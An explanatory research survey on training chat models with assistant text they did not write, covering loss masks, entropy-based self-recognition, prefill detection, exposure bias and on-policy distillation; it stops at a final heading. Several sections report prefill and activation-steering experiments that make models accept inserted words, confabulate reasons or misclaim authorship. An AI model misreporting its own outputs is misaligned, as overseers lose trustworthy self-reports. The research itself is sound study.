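# Training language models on assistant text they would not have written

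## What does it mean to train a model on words it did not write?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to reply to people as an assistant. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude began as programs for continuing any kind of text, and training on example conversations was one of the main things that turned them into conversation partners. Sometimes a person writes the assistant's half of these examples, very often another language model does, and sometimes an engineer assembles it from pieces of existing conversations. The model is then trained to produce those words as its own, including words it would almost never have chosen. Researchers have begun to measure how this affects a model's skills, its confidence and the truth of what it says, and the answer depends a good deal on what "its own words" means.

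### Roles, next tokens and the loss mask

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A conversation therefore has to become a single string before the model can process it. A chat template does this conversion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this stage of training, shows the template in code. The template puts markers around each message and labels it with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. When the model is in use, the string ends with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

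Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes finished transcripts and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so as to raise the probability of the assistant turns, token by token. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is the one that developers already use in pretraining on general text. SFT adds a loss mask, a setting that marks each token either as a target to produce or as context to read:

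$$L = -\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $y_t$ given the tokens before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for a target and 0 for context. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of open training data for chat models, gives the same formula, with the target tokens running from each assistant marker to the next user marker. In the code that *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes, every position in the system and user messages has the label −100, which the loss ignores, and every position in the assistant turn keeps its real token as the label.

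During this process, the model predicts each token of the transcript from the tokens before it, without generating any text of its own. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely, even if the model would have written something different several words earlier.

Developers differ over which assistant turns to include in the loss. Lambert describes two common choices for long conversations, which are to compute the loss on every assistant turn or only on the last one. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using both, the first for a version of the model that answers directly and the second for a version that reasons before answering. Developers can also mask selected turns. *OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026), which trains a model to repair hardware designs, removed the loss from assistant turns with malformed tool calls or reasoning longer than 8,192 tokens,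 but kept those turns in the context.

Nothing in the markers, the mask or the loss has a place for the author's name. A recipe in *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model of about 70 billion parameters, makes this vivid. Its developers had a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, play both a student and a teacher working through mathematics problems. For one set of training conversations they labelled the student "assistant" and the teacher "user". For another they swapped the labels. Whichever side carries the assistant label supplies the words that K2-V2 learns to say, though K2-V2 wrote neither side. Authorship can still leak through the wording: GPT-OSS sometimes wrote phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT" in its reasoning, and the developers had to filter them out by matching the text. (Whether a model can detect subtler traces of another author is an experimental question of its own.)

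### Where the words come from

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. The rule it uses to choose its next action is called a "policy". For a language model, the action is the next token. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides training methods by the source of the text. On-policy text is sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and all other text is off-policy.

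The update is mathematically the same except for the distribution of the data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies a standard RL method and arrives at a gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) of the same form as in ordinary SFT.

Human demonstrations are the oldest kind of off-policy text. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples, such as No Robots, gave state-of-the-art results; since then, large synthetic sets have worked best on most tasks. "Synthetic" usually means that another model wrote the answers. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers in K2-V2's core data, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 were the main sources for the later *K2-Horizon* (2026). Cui and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 8,447 successful repair sessions by DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and its success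 rate on a hardware-repair benchmark rose from 40.8 to 66.8 per cent. This gain helps explain why developers keep training on other models' text.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, call text written by a different model "off-model". They use this narrower term instead of "off-policy" because in some of their experiments GPT-4.1 drafted a response and the model in training rewrote it. The rewrite is off-policy by the usual definition, since the model would not have written it from the question alone. But the wording is the model's own, and training on it gave different results from training on GPT-4.1's wording.

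Changing the prompt has a similar effect. In an experiment from *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models answered questions under an instruction to talk like a pirate and were then trained on their own answers with the instruction removed. Although these answers were not off-model, they were off-policy, because the model would have been very unlikely to write them under the ordinary prompt.

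Edited and spliced turns may have no single author. De la Fuente and Conmy inserted the same sentence before every worked solution in a training set, stating that the final answer always goes in a box. In another experiment, they replaced the stated reasons in finished responses with different ones but kept the practical advice.

Training data can also be more or less on-policy, because the model changes as it trains. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as fitting a moving model to fixed targets, so an answer sampled from the model is, strictly, off-policy once the model has been updated. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared several points on this scale, from least to most on-policy: answers from a much larger model, answers from the model before training, answers regenerated at the start of each pass through the data, and RL with fresh samples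 throughout. Training only on answers from the starting model did not prevent the loss of other skills, but regenerating the answers at each pass reduced it substantially. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) warns that text from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs, may look like the model's own and still not match its distribution.

### What "would never have produced" can mean

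A model gives some probability to nearly every text, so Zhao and colleagues use a small threshold, rather than zero probability, to define what a model would "never" write. They count a next-token choice as available to a model only if the model, generating freely from typical prompts, reaches that point and makes that choice at least that often. Two other tests are easier to use in practice.

One measure of how surprising a model finds a text is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. Higher values mean more surprising text, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a reply has twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, each token contributes −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, and the total is about 2.1. If we replace one token with another that has probability 0.0001, and the other nineteen keep their probabilities,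 the new token alone contributes 9.2 nats and the total rises to about 11.2. The average per token is still only 0.56 nats, the same as for a reply in which every token has probability 0.57.

| Twenty-token reply | Total NLL (nats) | Average per token | Chance of sampling exactly this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token at 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.11 | about 1 in 8 |
| One token at 0.0001, the rest at 0.9 | 11.2 | 0.56 | about 1 in 75,000 |
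| Every token at 0.57 | 11.2 | 0.56 | about 1 in 75,000 |

The last two rows could describe very different texts. One could be a sentence in the model's usual style with a single name or number it would not have written, and the other a sentence written entirely in someone else's style. Per-token values can distinguish them, but the total and average NLL cannot. The average is even less useful for detecting a substitution in a longer reply. In 500 tokens, the same single substitution raises it only from 0.105 to 0.124. The total can be high simply because a reply is long. A 500-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 1 in 10²³, even though all of it is typical of the model. An NLL therefore means little unless it is compared with the NLLs of the model's own replies to the same prompt.

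Even a reply the model wrote itself can contain tokens to which it gave a low probability, so one unlikely token doesn't prove that someone else wrote the text. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tracked the word "Wait" through a single reasoning trace. An early occurrence had a log-probability 0.47 standard deviations above the average for the trace, and a late one was 4.13 standard deviations below it.

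The other test is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answer ever turns up, in any wording. Khan and colleagues did this with MATH, a set of competition problems. Before fine-tuning, their model solved 48.1 per cent of the problems in a single attempt and 62.0 per cent in at least one of a hundred attempts. For the other 38 per cent, the model would not have produced a correct solution in any practical sense. The test is limited by the number of samples, because an answer that never appears in a hundred tries could still have a true frequency of up to about 3 per cent.

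The two tests can give different results. A human expert's explanation may be full of phrases the model would not use, yet reach the answer the model gives every time. Another reply may read exactly like the model's own but contain a date the model has never produced.

### The push from an unlikely word

The more a token surprises the model, the larger the correction from training on it. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that if the target token has probability $p$, the SFT loss pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability.

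In the twenty-token example, each ordinary token gets a push of 0.1 and the unlikely token gets 0.9999, ten times as much and about a third of the total for the reply. If the ordinary tokens had each had a probability of 0.99, as tokens in predictable prose often do, the unlikely token would have received 84 per cent of the total. The update also pushes down the alternatives to the unlikely token. If the model had given one of them a probability of 0.9, that alternative gets a downward push of 0.9. In a reply where every token has a probability of 0.57, each push is only 0.43, but the twenty pushes add up to 8.6, about three times the total for the reply with one unlikely token.

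Training a model on text it did not write changes its outputs by adjusting weights that it also uses in every other context. A large correction in one place can therefore disturb its behaviour elsewhere.

For on-policy text, the same formula gives pushes that cancel on average. A token with probability $p$ is the target in a fraction $p$ of samples, where it is pushed up by $1-p$, and in the remaining $1-p$ of samples it is pushed down by $p$. Training on a model's own fresh samples therefore moves it in a systematic direction only if the samples are selected, for example by keeping only the correct answers. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that in RL, most of the gradient comes from sequences and tokens that were already probable, because the model generated the text.

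A strong push toward an unlikely target can help or harm the model. Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons a target can have low probability. The model may spread its probability over many tokens (high entropy), in which case the target may contain something worth learning. Or it may put most of its probability on a different, good continuation, in which case the target may be noise that overwrites useful knowledge. The SFT loss depends only on $p$, the target's probability, so it treats both cases alike.

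### Four things that training can change

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them are correct. Researchers measure confidence from either the token probabilities or what the model states in words, and the two may differ. Consistency is whether the model gives the same answer when somebody repeats the question, rephrases it or changes the setting. Self-knowledge is whether the model's statements about itself are true, including statements about what it knows, what it can do and how it will behave.

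Any of these can change without the others. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is consistent but inaccurate. Suppose fine-tuning on an expert's confident prose raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent and its stated confidence from 60 to 95 per cent. The model has become more accurate but much worse calibrated. In Khan and colleagues' results on MATH, SFT raised single-attempt accuracy from 48.1 to 62.4 per cent, while the entropy of the answers, which here measures how much repeated answers to the same problem vary, fell from 2.45 to 0.85. RL reached a similar accuracy, 63.5 per cent, but its answers varied more, with an entropy of 1.35. Late in one of the SFT runs, the NLL of the reference solutions to unseen problems more than doubled while accuracy was still rising.

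Self-knowledge is the hardest of the four to test, because a model can learn true statements about itself by rote. K2-V2's developers collected about 3,000 English questions about the model's identity and had GPT-OSS-120B write the answers from a description of K2-V2. A model can learn to name its maker from such data without getting better at predicting which mathematics problems it will get wrong.

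## Can a model tell that words in its turn are not its own?

The chat format does not record who wrote an assistant turn, so a model reading an inserted answer can judge its source only from the words and its own predictions of what should have come next. Researchers have found two kinds of recognition. In implicit recognition, a model processes its own text differently from other text, which shows in its output probabilities or internal activity. In explicit recognition, the model correctly answers when asked whether it wrote the text. Many tests of explicit recognition use a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the assistant turn for the model to continue.

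### Lower entropy on its own text

The main evidence for implicit recognition concerns the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If a model puts 99.7 per cent on one token and the rest on a single alternative, the entropy is about 0.02 nats. An even split among six tokens gives 1.79 nats. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next token, whereas the NLL depends on which token actually came.

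Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. This comparison alone proves little, because web text also differs from chat answers in subject, style and format. To control for this, they gave the same 20 questions (such as "How do vaccines work?") to Llama and four other chat models, from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, and had each model read all five sets of answers in the assistant turn. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers, so Llama's result can't be explained just by its prose being easier for any model to predict. The same pattern appeared when all five models wrote and read in the role of a pirate or a scientist.

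The paper reports that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on off-policy text, but the gap depends a lot on the comparison and the size of the model. When the comparison was with other models' answers to the same questions, the gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Llama's entropy on its own answers was also lower in the assistant turn than in the user turn or without chat markers. The base version of Llama, which has had no chat training, had nearly the same entropy on Llama's answers as on other models' answers.

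### Why training on other authors' text was enough

Since the base model shows no such gap, later training must create it. G. and Lindsey looked for the stage responsible using OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with a public checkpoint for each stage. After SFT, OLMo-3 went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them.

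| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Entropy on its own text, in the assistant turn | Entropy on its own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening here |

It would be natural to expect that a model must practise on its own text before it can treat that text differently. But SFT and DPO, as G. and Lindsey point out, are both off-policy methods, and the effect was already there after SFT. (This is a single sequence of training stages, so it can't show what DPO or RLVR would have done without SFT first.)

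Their explanation starts from the way a model reacts to surprise. They took a fixed context, appended one token, and measured the entropy of the model's next prediction. By repeating this with likely and unlikely tokens, they could see how the surprise of one token affects uncertainty about the next. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

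$H$ is the entropy before the added token, $H'$ is the entropy after it, and $S$ is the token's surprise (its NLL). The constants $a$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the first term positive, which raises entropy.

When a model samples from its own distribution, $S$ equals $H$ on average, because entropy is the average NLL of the tokens the model samples. The first term then averages zero, leaving only $\beta$. For web text, $\beta$ was near zero in both the base and chat models. At the start of a chat reply, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy dropped even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Another author's answer tends to contain tokens that are more surprising than expected, which counteract the drop.

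Changing the model's internal activity gave a consistent result. Llama has an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, and shifting its activity towards "high surprise" raised the entropy of its output. Llama also represents entropy, but shifting that representation hardly changed the output. So surprise is at least part of the cause of the higher entropy, although G. and Lindsey do not know how it has this effect.

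SFT could start this process without any on-policy text. It trains the model only on assistant turns, which makes the model more confident there. A more confident model writes answers with few surprising tokens, and when it reads those answers back, the low surprise reduces its entropy further. G. and Lindsey suggest this as one possibility but have not tested it directly. If it is right, the model recognises text that fits its current predictions, wherever it learned them.

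### Asking the model whether someone else wrote its answer

Whether words are a model's own depends on the prompt. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama nearly always writes about the same one. G. and Lindsey asked it to describe haggis, took the first words of its answer, "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of its answer to the open question. Llama then continued with higher entropy than when the same words followed the haggis question. This happened in all eight subject areas they tried, while the base model showed the reverse. It seems the chat model had already chosen a topic before its first word, and the prefill conflicted with that choice.

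Llama could also report such a conflict. It was told there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and it had to answer the question and then give a verdict on whether this had happened. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. To find out what the verdict depended on, G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis" and left the text unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When Llama had answered the open question without a prefill, the same swap made it report that its answer was not its own, in all eight areas. The swap worked even when made after the answer was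 complete, just before the model began to assess it. Llama must therefore compare the answer with its stored results for the question at the time it reports.

This comparison doesn't seem to use the surprise signal. When the researchers applied only the part of the edit along the model's surprise and entropy directions, the verdict didn't change. The rest of the edit reproduced the whole effect. The two kinds of recognition therefore have different mechanisms, at least in this test. We also can't take the model's stated reasons at face value. In one transcript, Llama justified a correct verdict by calling the opening more poetic than its usual tone, but the memory edits changed verdicts without changing the text.

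The separation is less clean when there is no earlier question to consult. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it was the author. Llama gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 on its own summaries and near zero on human ones. When Llama had written the summaries in character, the probability of "Me" fell as the entropy gap grew, from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate. Steering the model's activity along an entropy direction moved this probability between about 0.05 and 0.99 for both its own and human summaries. This suggests that entropy affects how readily Llama claims a text more than how well it tells its own text from others'. Llama also correctly disclaimed famous passages it had memorised, even though it read them with very low entropy, which is another reason for caution about explaining its claims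 by entropy alone.

### The disowned word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a related experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. The experimenter filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually apologised and called the word an accident.

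In other trials, the experimenter recorded the model's internal activity when it was about to talk about bread, then added that pattern while the model was reading the original sentence. The visible conversation was unchanged, but the model tended to accept the word as intended, and it made up an explanation for why it had thought of bread.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran two controls. Adding the concept of an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the right concept after the prefill, during the follow-up question, did not reduce the apologies either. The model's answer therefore depended on its activity before the word appeared, which agrees with the memory edits in Llama. Among the Claude models tested, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. It peaked at a different depth in the network from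 the other kinds of self-report in the study, and Lindsey stresses that all of these abilities are highly unreliable.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows about introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a different test of Lindsey's, in which models report that someone has put a concept into their activity. It added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever the cause. The unrelated-word control makes that explanation harder to apply to the disowned word. But a model could pass the disowned-word test by checking whether the word fits its earlier activity, without any representation of having intended to say it. That check may be enough to judge authorship.

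### Detection and silent resistance

Random words are easy for a model to detect. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead used plausible text on harmless subjects. They wrote 1,527 questions of the type "tea or coffee?", asked each in seven wordings, and kept those on which a model chose the same side every time. They then inserted text that argued for one side or the other, as the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of its previous text was its own, without letting it reason before answering.

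When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was. It never flagged an untouched answer as inserted. Four of the eight models in the main comparison almost never detected inserted text. The default question underestimates detection, since Opus 4.5 caught 95 per cent of the reasoning prefills under the strongest prompting tested. But it mostly recognised these prefills by their format, since 97 per cent of its explanations mentioned unusual structure, above all a visible "thinking" tag that it rarely writes in reply to casual questions. For prefilled answers, 77 per cent of the explanations mentioned a mismatch of voice.

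Models also returned to their usual preference without reporting any tampering. In one case, the inserted turn chose upbeat pop for background music, but Opus 4.5 picked lo-fi beats, its normal choice, when asked for a final answer. In 28 per cent of trials with a complete inserted turn, it returned to its usual preference but still claimed the text as its own. In 28 per cent of trials with prefilled answers, it flagged the tampering but went along with the inserted opinion.

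Whether the model detected the inserted text and whether it changed sides depended on different features of the text. In some trials the target model had written the text itself, under instructions to argue for a given side, which makes it off-policy. In others a different model had then reworded it, which makes it off-model. Rewording multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect the text by nearly five, but had little effect on whether it changed sides. The odds of changing sides were about 32 times higher when the text argued against the model's usual opinion. So when a model returns to its usual answer, we can't conclude that it has noticed another author, because a stable preference is enough to explain the return.

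In longer conversations, 14 models had to tell original assistant turns from replacements. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. When models were simply asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Wang and colleagues also found that cues with little connection to authorship affected the models' judgements. Some models were more willing to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all programming sessions, including most of its own successful ones.

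### Recognising an author from a single text

Models are much worse at recognising their own writing without the conversation. The ten models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) did little better than chance at naming which of them had written a text, and most of them rarely named themselves as the author. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five models whether they had written particular pieces of code. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own code and on other code, was between 49 and 58 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

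When the models had to tell their own program from another model's, they mostly chose the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84 per cent of the time against DeepSeek, whose code was usually shorter than its own, and 32 per cent of the time against GPT-5, whose code was usually longer. A classifier trained on the same programs could find traces of authorship in them. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier could also use the models' activations to separate model-written news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. The models' answers don't reliably reflect this information.

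The strongest current models are much better at the broader task of identifying who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed a model one text at a time, with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight companies, it was right 20 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 35 per cent of the time.

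Three of the detectors, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, wrongly attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. The detectors cited specific habits that they also associate with Claude, such as dry wit, rather than defaulting to a famous company, as detectors often do when they can't identify a model. They found these habits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Desai and colleagues note that this is consistent with Anthropic's reports that the developers of both models had trained on Claude's outputs. If those reports are correct, the detectors may have identified the source of the style even though they misidentified the model that wrote the texts.

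Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, named the exact model behind about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Accuracy depends on previous exposure to an author's writing, whether the author is a model or a person. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It was right for 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and for none of those by people it rated as unknown. A new model has had little exposure to its own writing, so it can be very good at identifying authors and still have no special knowledge of how it writes.

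### What recognition implies for training

During SFT, a model reads outside text in its own assistant turn, just as Llama read Qwen's answers in the entropy experiment, so the signs of unfamiliar text should be present then too. But the SFT loss produces the strongest updates on unlikely words, which are the words that mark the text as foreign. It does not use the signs of unfamiliarity to discount the text.

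Explicit recognition offers even less protection. Llama made the comparison when it reported on its answer, and ordinary training transcripts contain no request for such a report. Even if they did, correctly recognising that the words were not its own would not stop the optimiser from changing the model's weights.

A model might learn to write in the outside style only when the preceding text already looks like someone else's. This could limit the effect on its normal behaviour, but only for later tokens, which the model learns to predict from a context that includes the other author's earlier words. At the first token, the context contains only the prompt, and similar prompts will appear in normal use. Training still pushes the model towards the other author's opening word there.

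Training also changes what counts as the model's own text. OLMo-3 learned from off-policy text during SFT, and afterwards had lower entropy on the answers it had learned to write. If Kimi K3 did acquire its style from Claude, that style is now on-policy for Kimi, because its current weights produce it. We therefore can't tell from low entropy after training whether the model would have written such text before.

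None of these experiments trained a model on text it had recognised as not its own and then measured what it learned. To do this, researchers would have to record the model's entropy on each training example and whether it identified the example as its own, train on the examples, and check whether those it had recognised as not its own changed its ordinary answers less than the others did. They would also need to compare examples that the model found equally improbable, since less probable text produces larger updates anyway.

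## Why do small errors grow when a model has practised only on others' text?

During SFT, a model predicts each token from earlier words that another author wrote. In use, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Ranzato and colleagues in 2016. A model that learns algebra from correct solutions may get no practice in continuing from a line with a wrong sign. If a wrong line makes the next line more likely to be wrong, small errors compound.

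### Going off course

The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a task of T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. The learner departs from the expert with probability e per step, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Ross and Bagnell had shown earlier that the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to eT². The learner has about an eT chance of making a mistake during the task, and its first mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered. Nothing in its training limits how badly it does there, so one mistake can spoil up to T steps.

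Suppose a model writes a 100-step solution and has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step while it is on course. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If it recovers immediately, the expected number is 100 × 0.01, or one.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Expected steps off course, no recovery | Expected steps off course, immediate recovery |
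|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 19 | 0.2 |

At an error rate of 0.001, doubling the length of the text nearly quadruples the damage if the model never recovers from an error, but only doubles it if the model recovers immediately.

Two conditions must hold for the extra loss to grow only in proportion to T. Mistakes must be repairable, meaning that an expert who took over after any mistake could keep the extra loss below some amount u. The learner must also have the low error rate e in the situations it reaches itself. The extra loss is then at most uTe. Copying an expert does not ensure a low error rate in those situations, so a learner can fail badly at a task where every mistake is easy to repair, because it has never seen anyone repair one.

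The usual training measurements can miss this problem. Block, Zhang and colleagues (*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, 2024) trained networks to copy an expert that controlled simulated walking robots for 1,000 steps. The networks' reward over a whole run swung sharply from one weight update to the next, while their error in copying single actions barely changed. Averaging the weights over many updates removed most of the swings. For a language model, the NLL of held-out reference answers is the equivalent of the single-action error, so a low NLL doesn't guarantee good long answers.

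### Practising on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") and tested it on tasks that included steering a car in a racing game. The human expert drives first, and the learner trains on what the expert saw and did. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the correct steering, including those at the edge of the track where a good driver rarely ends up. The learner trains on these labelled situations together with all the earlier data, then drives again. In early rounds, the expert can also drive part of the time, because the learner still drives so badly that it visits places it will later avoid. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one version of the learner has a low error rate in the situations it creates, provided that some policy available to it could fit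 all the collected labels well.

In 2015, Bengio and colleagues applied a related method, scheduled sampling, to sequence models. It sometimes replaces the true previous token during training with one the model predicted. But the target is still the next token of the original text, which may no longer make sense after the replacement. DAgger avoids this because the expert responds to the situation the learner actually reached.

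Nobody could ask a person to label every token of every attempt, but another model can do it cheaply. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, derived their method explicitly from this line of work. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher reads the student's answer and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every one of those positions, and the updated student writes new answers. The loss is

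$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the student's answer, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. D measures how far apart two distributions are, and is often the KL divergence. The teacher never writes an answer of its own. If the student makes an arithmetic error, it learns how the teacher would continue after that error, which is useful only if the teacher can recover from it.

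Agarwal and colleagues tested this with T5 models, using a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. The students improved 2.1 times as much as with ordinary distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning. One of the ordinary methods gave the student the teacher's full probabilities on fixed text, so the richer feedback probably doesn't explain the gain by itself.

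The student may not need to see its own mistakes to benefit. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the teacher's text fixed but weighted each token by $p_S/(p_S+p_T)$, where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to it. This reduces the push towards tokens that are much more likely under the teacher than under the student. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 58.0 per cent after SFT, 62.6 with the weights and 62.8 with on-policy distillation. So part of the benefit of on-policy training may come from avoiding the large corrections that unlikely tokens cause. But the untrained student scored 60.2 when given the same instructions as the teacher, and with 500 problems, gaps of two or three points could be chance.

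### When copying is enough

The eT² result is a worst case, and a newer result is much more favourable to SFT. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra studied a learner that can match its expert exactly and trains with the same kind of loss as SFT. They showed that the distance between the learner's complete runs and the expert's shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, with no explicit dependence on the length of the demonstrations. Longer demonstrations give the learner more chances to go wrong, but they also give it more steps to learn from.

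On-policy distillation often beats copying, even though copying can work this well. A student too small to match its teacher could explain some of these results, but on-policy distillation also wins when the two have the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the missing factor is noise in the expert. In their model, the expert takes a good action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner should perform as well as the expert would without the noise.

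With fixed demonstrations, one slip by the expert can throw off every later step. If the expert has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step (η = 0.01), a 1,000-step demonstration has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no slips. That chance shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows at the same rate. On-policy training avoids this because the learner takes the earlier steps itself and asks the expert only about the next one. The expert's answer is free of noise 99 per cent of the time, even late in the task. The number of training rounds needed then grows no faster than the square of the task's length.

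Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on a small model that adds 31 numbers and gives the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate results. When the expert made no errors, the model learned fastest with SFT. They then gave the expert a 20 per cent chance of an error at each token and made everything after its first error random. With this expert, the model learned nothing from SFT in over a million interactions, and nothing from standard on-policy distillation. It reached perfect accuracy with the variant they recommend based on their theory, in which the model always writes its most probable token. Because it doesn't sample, its text contains no random slips.

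A test on school mathematics problems used a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 270 million as the student. On-policy methods clearly beat SFT even with the ordinary teacher, so noise can't fully explain their advantage. When the teacher sampled so randomly that it got every problem wrong, only one version of the new method learned anything. These noise levels are extreme. The guarantees also assume either that the learner knows what the noise looks like or that the clean expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

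### How well language models recover

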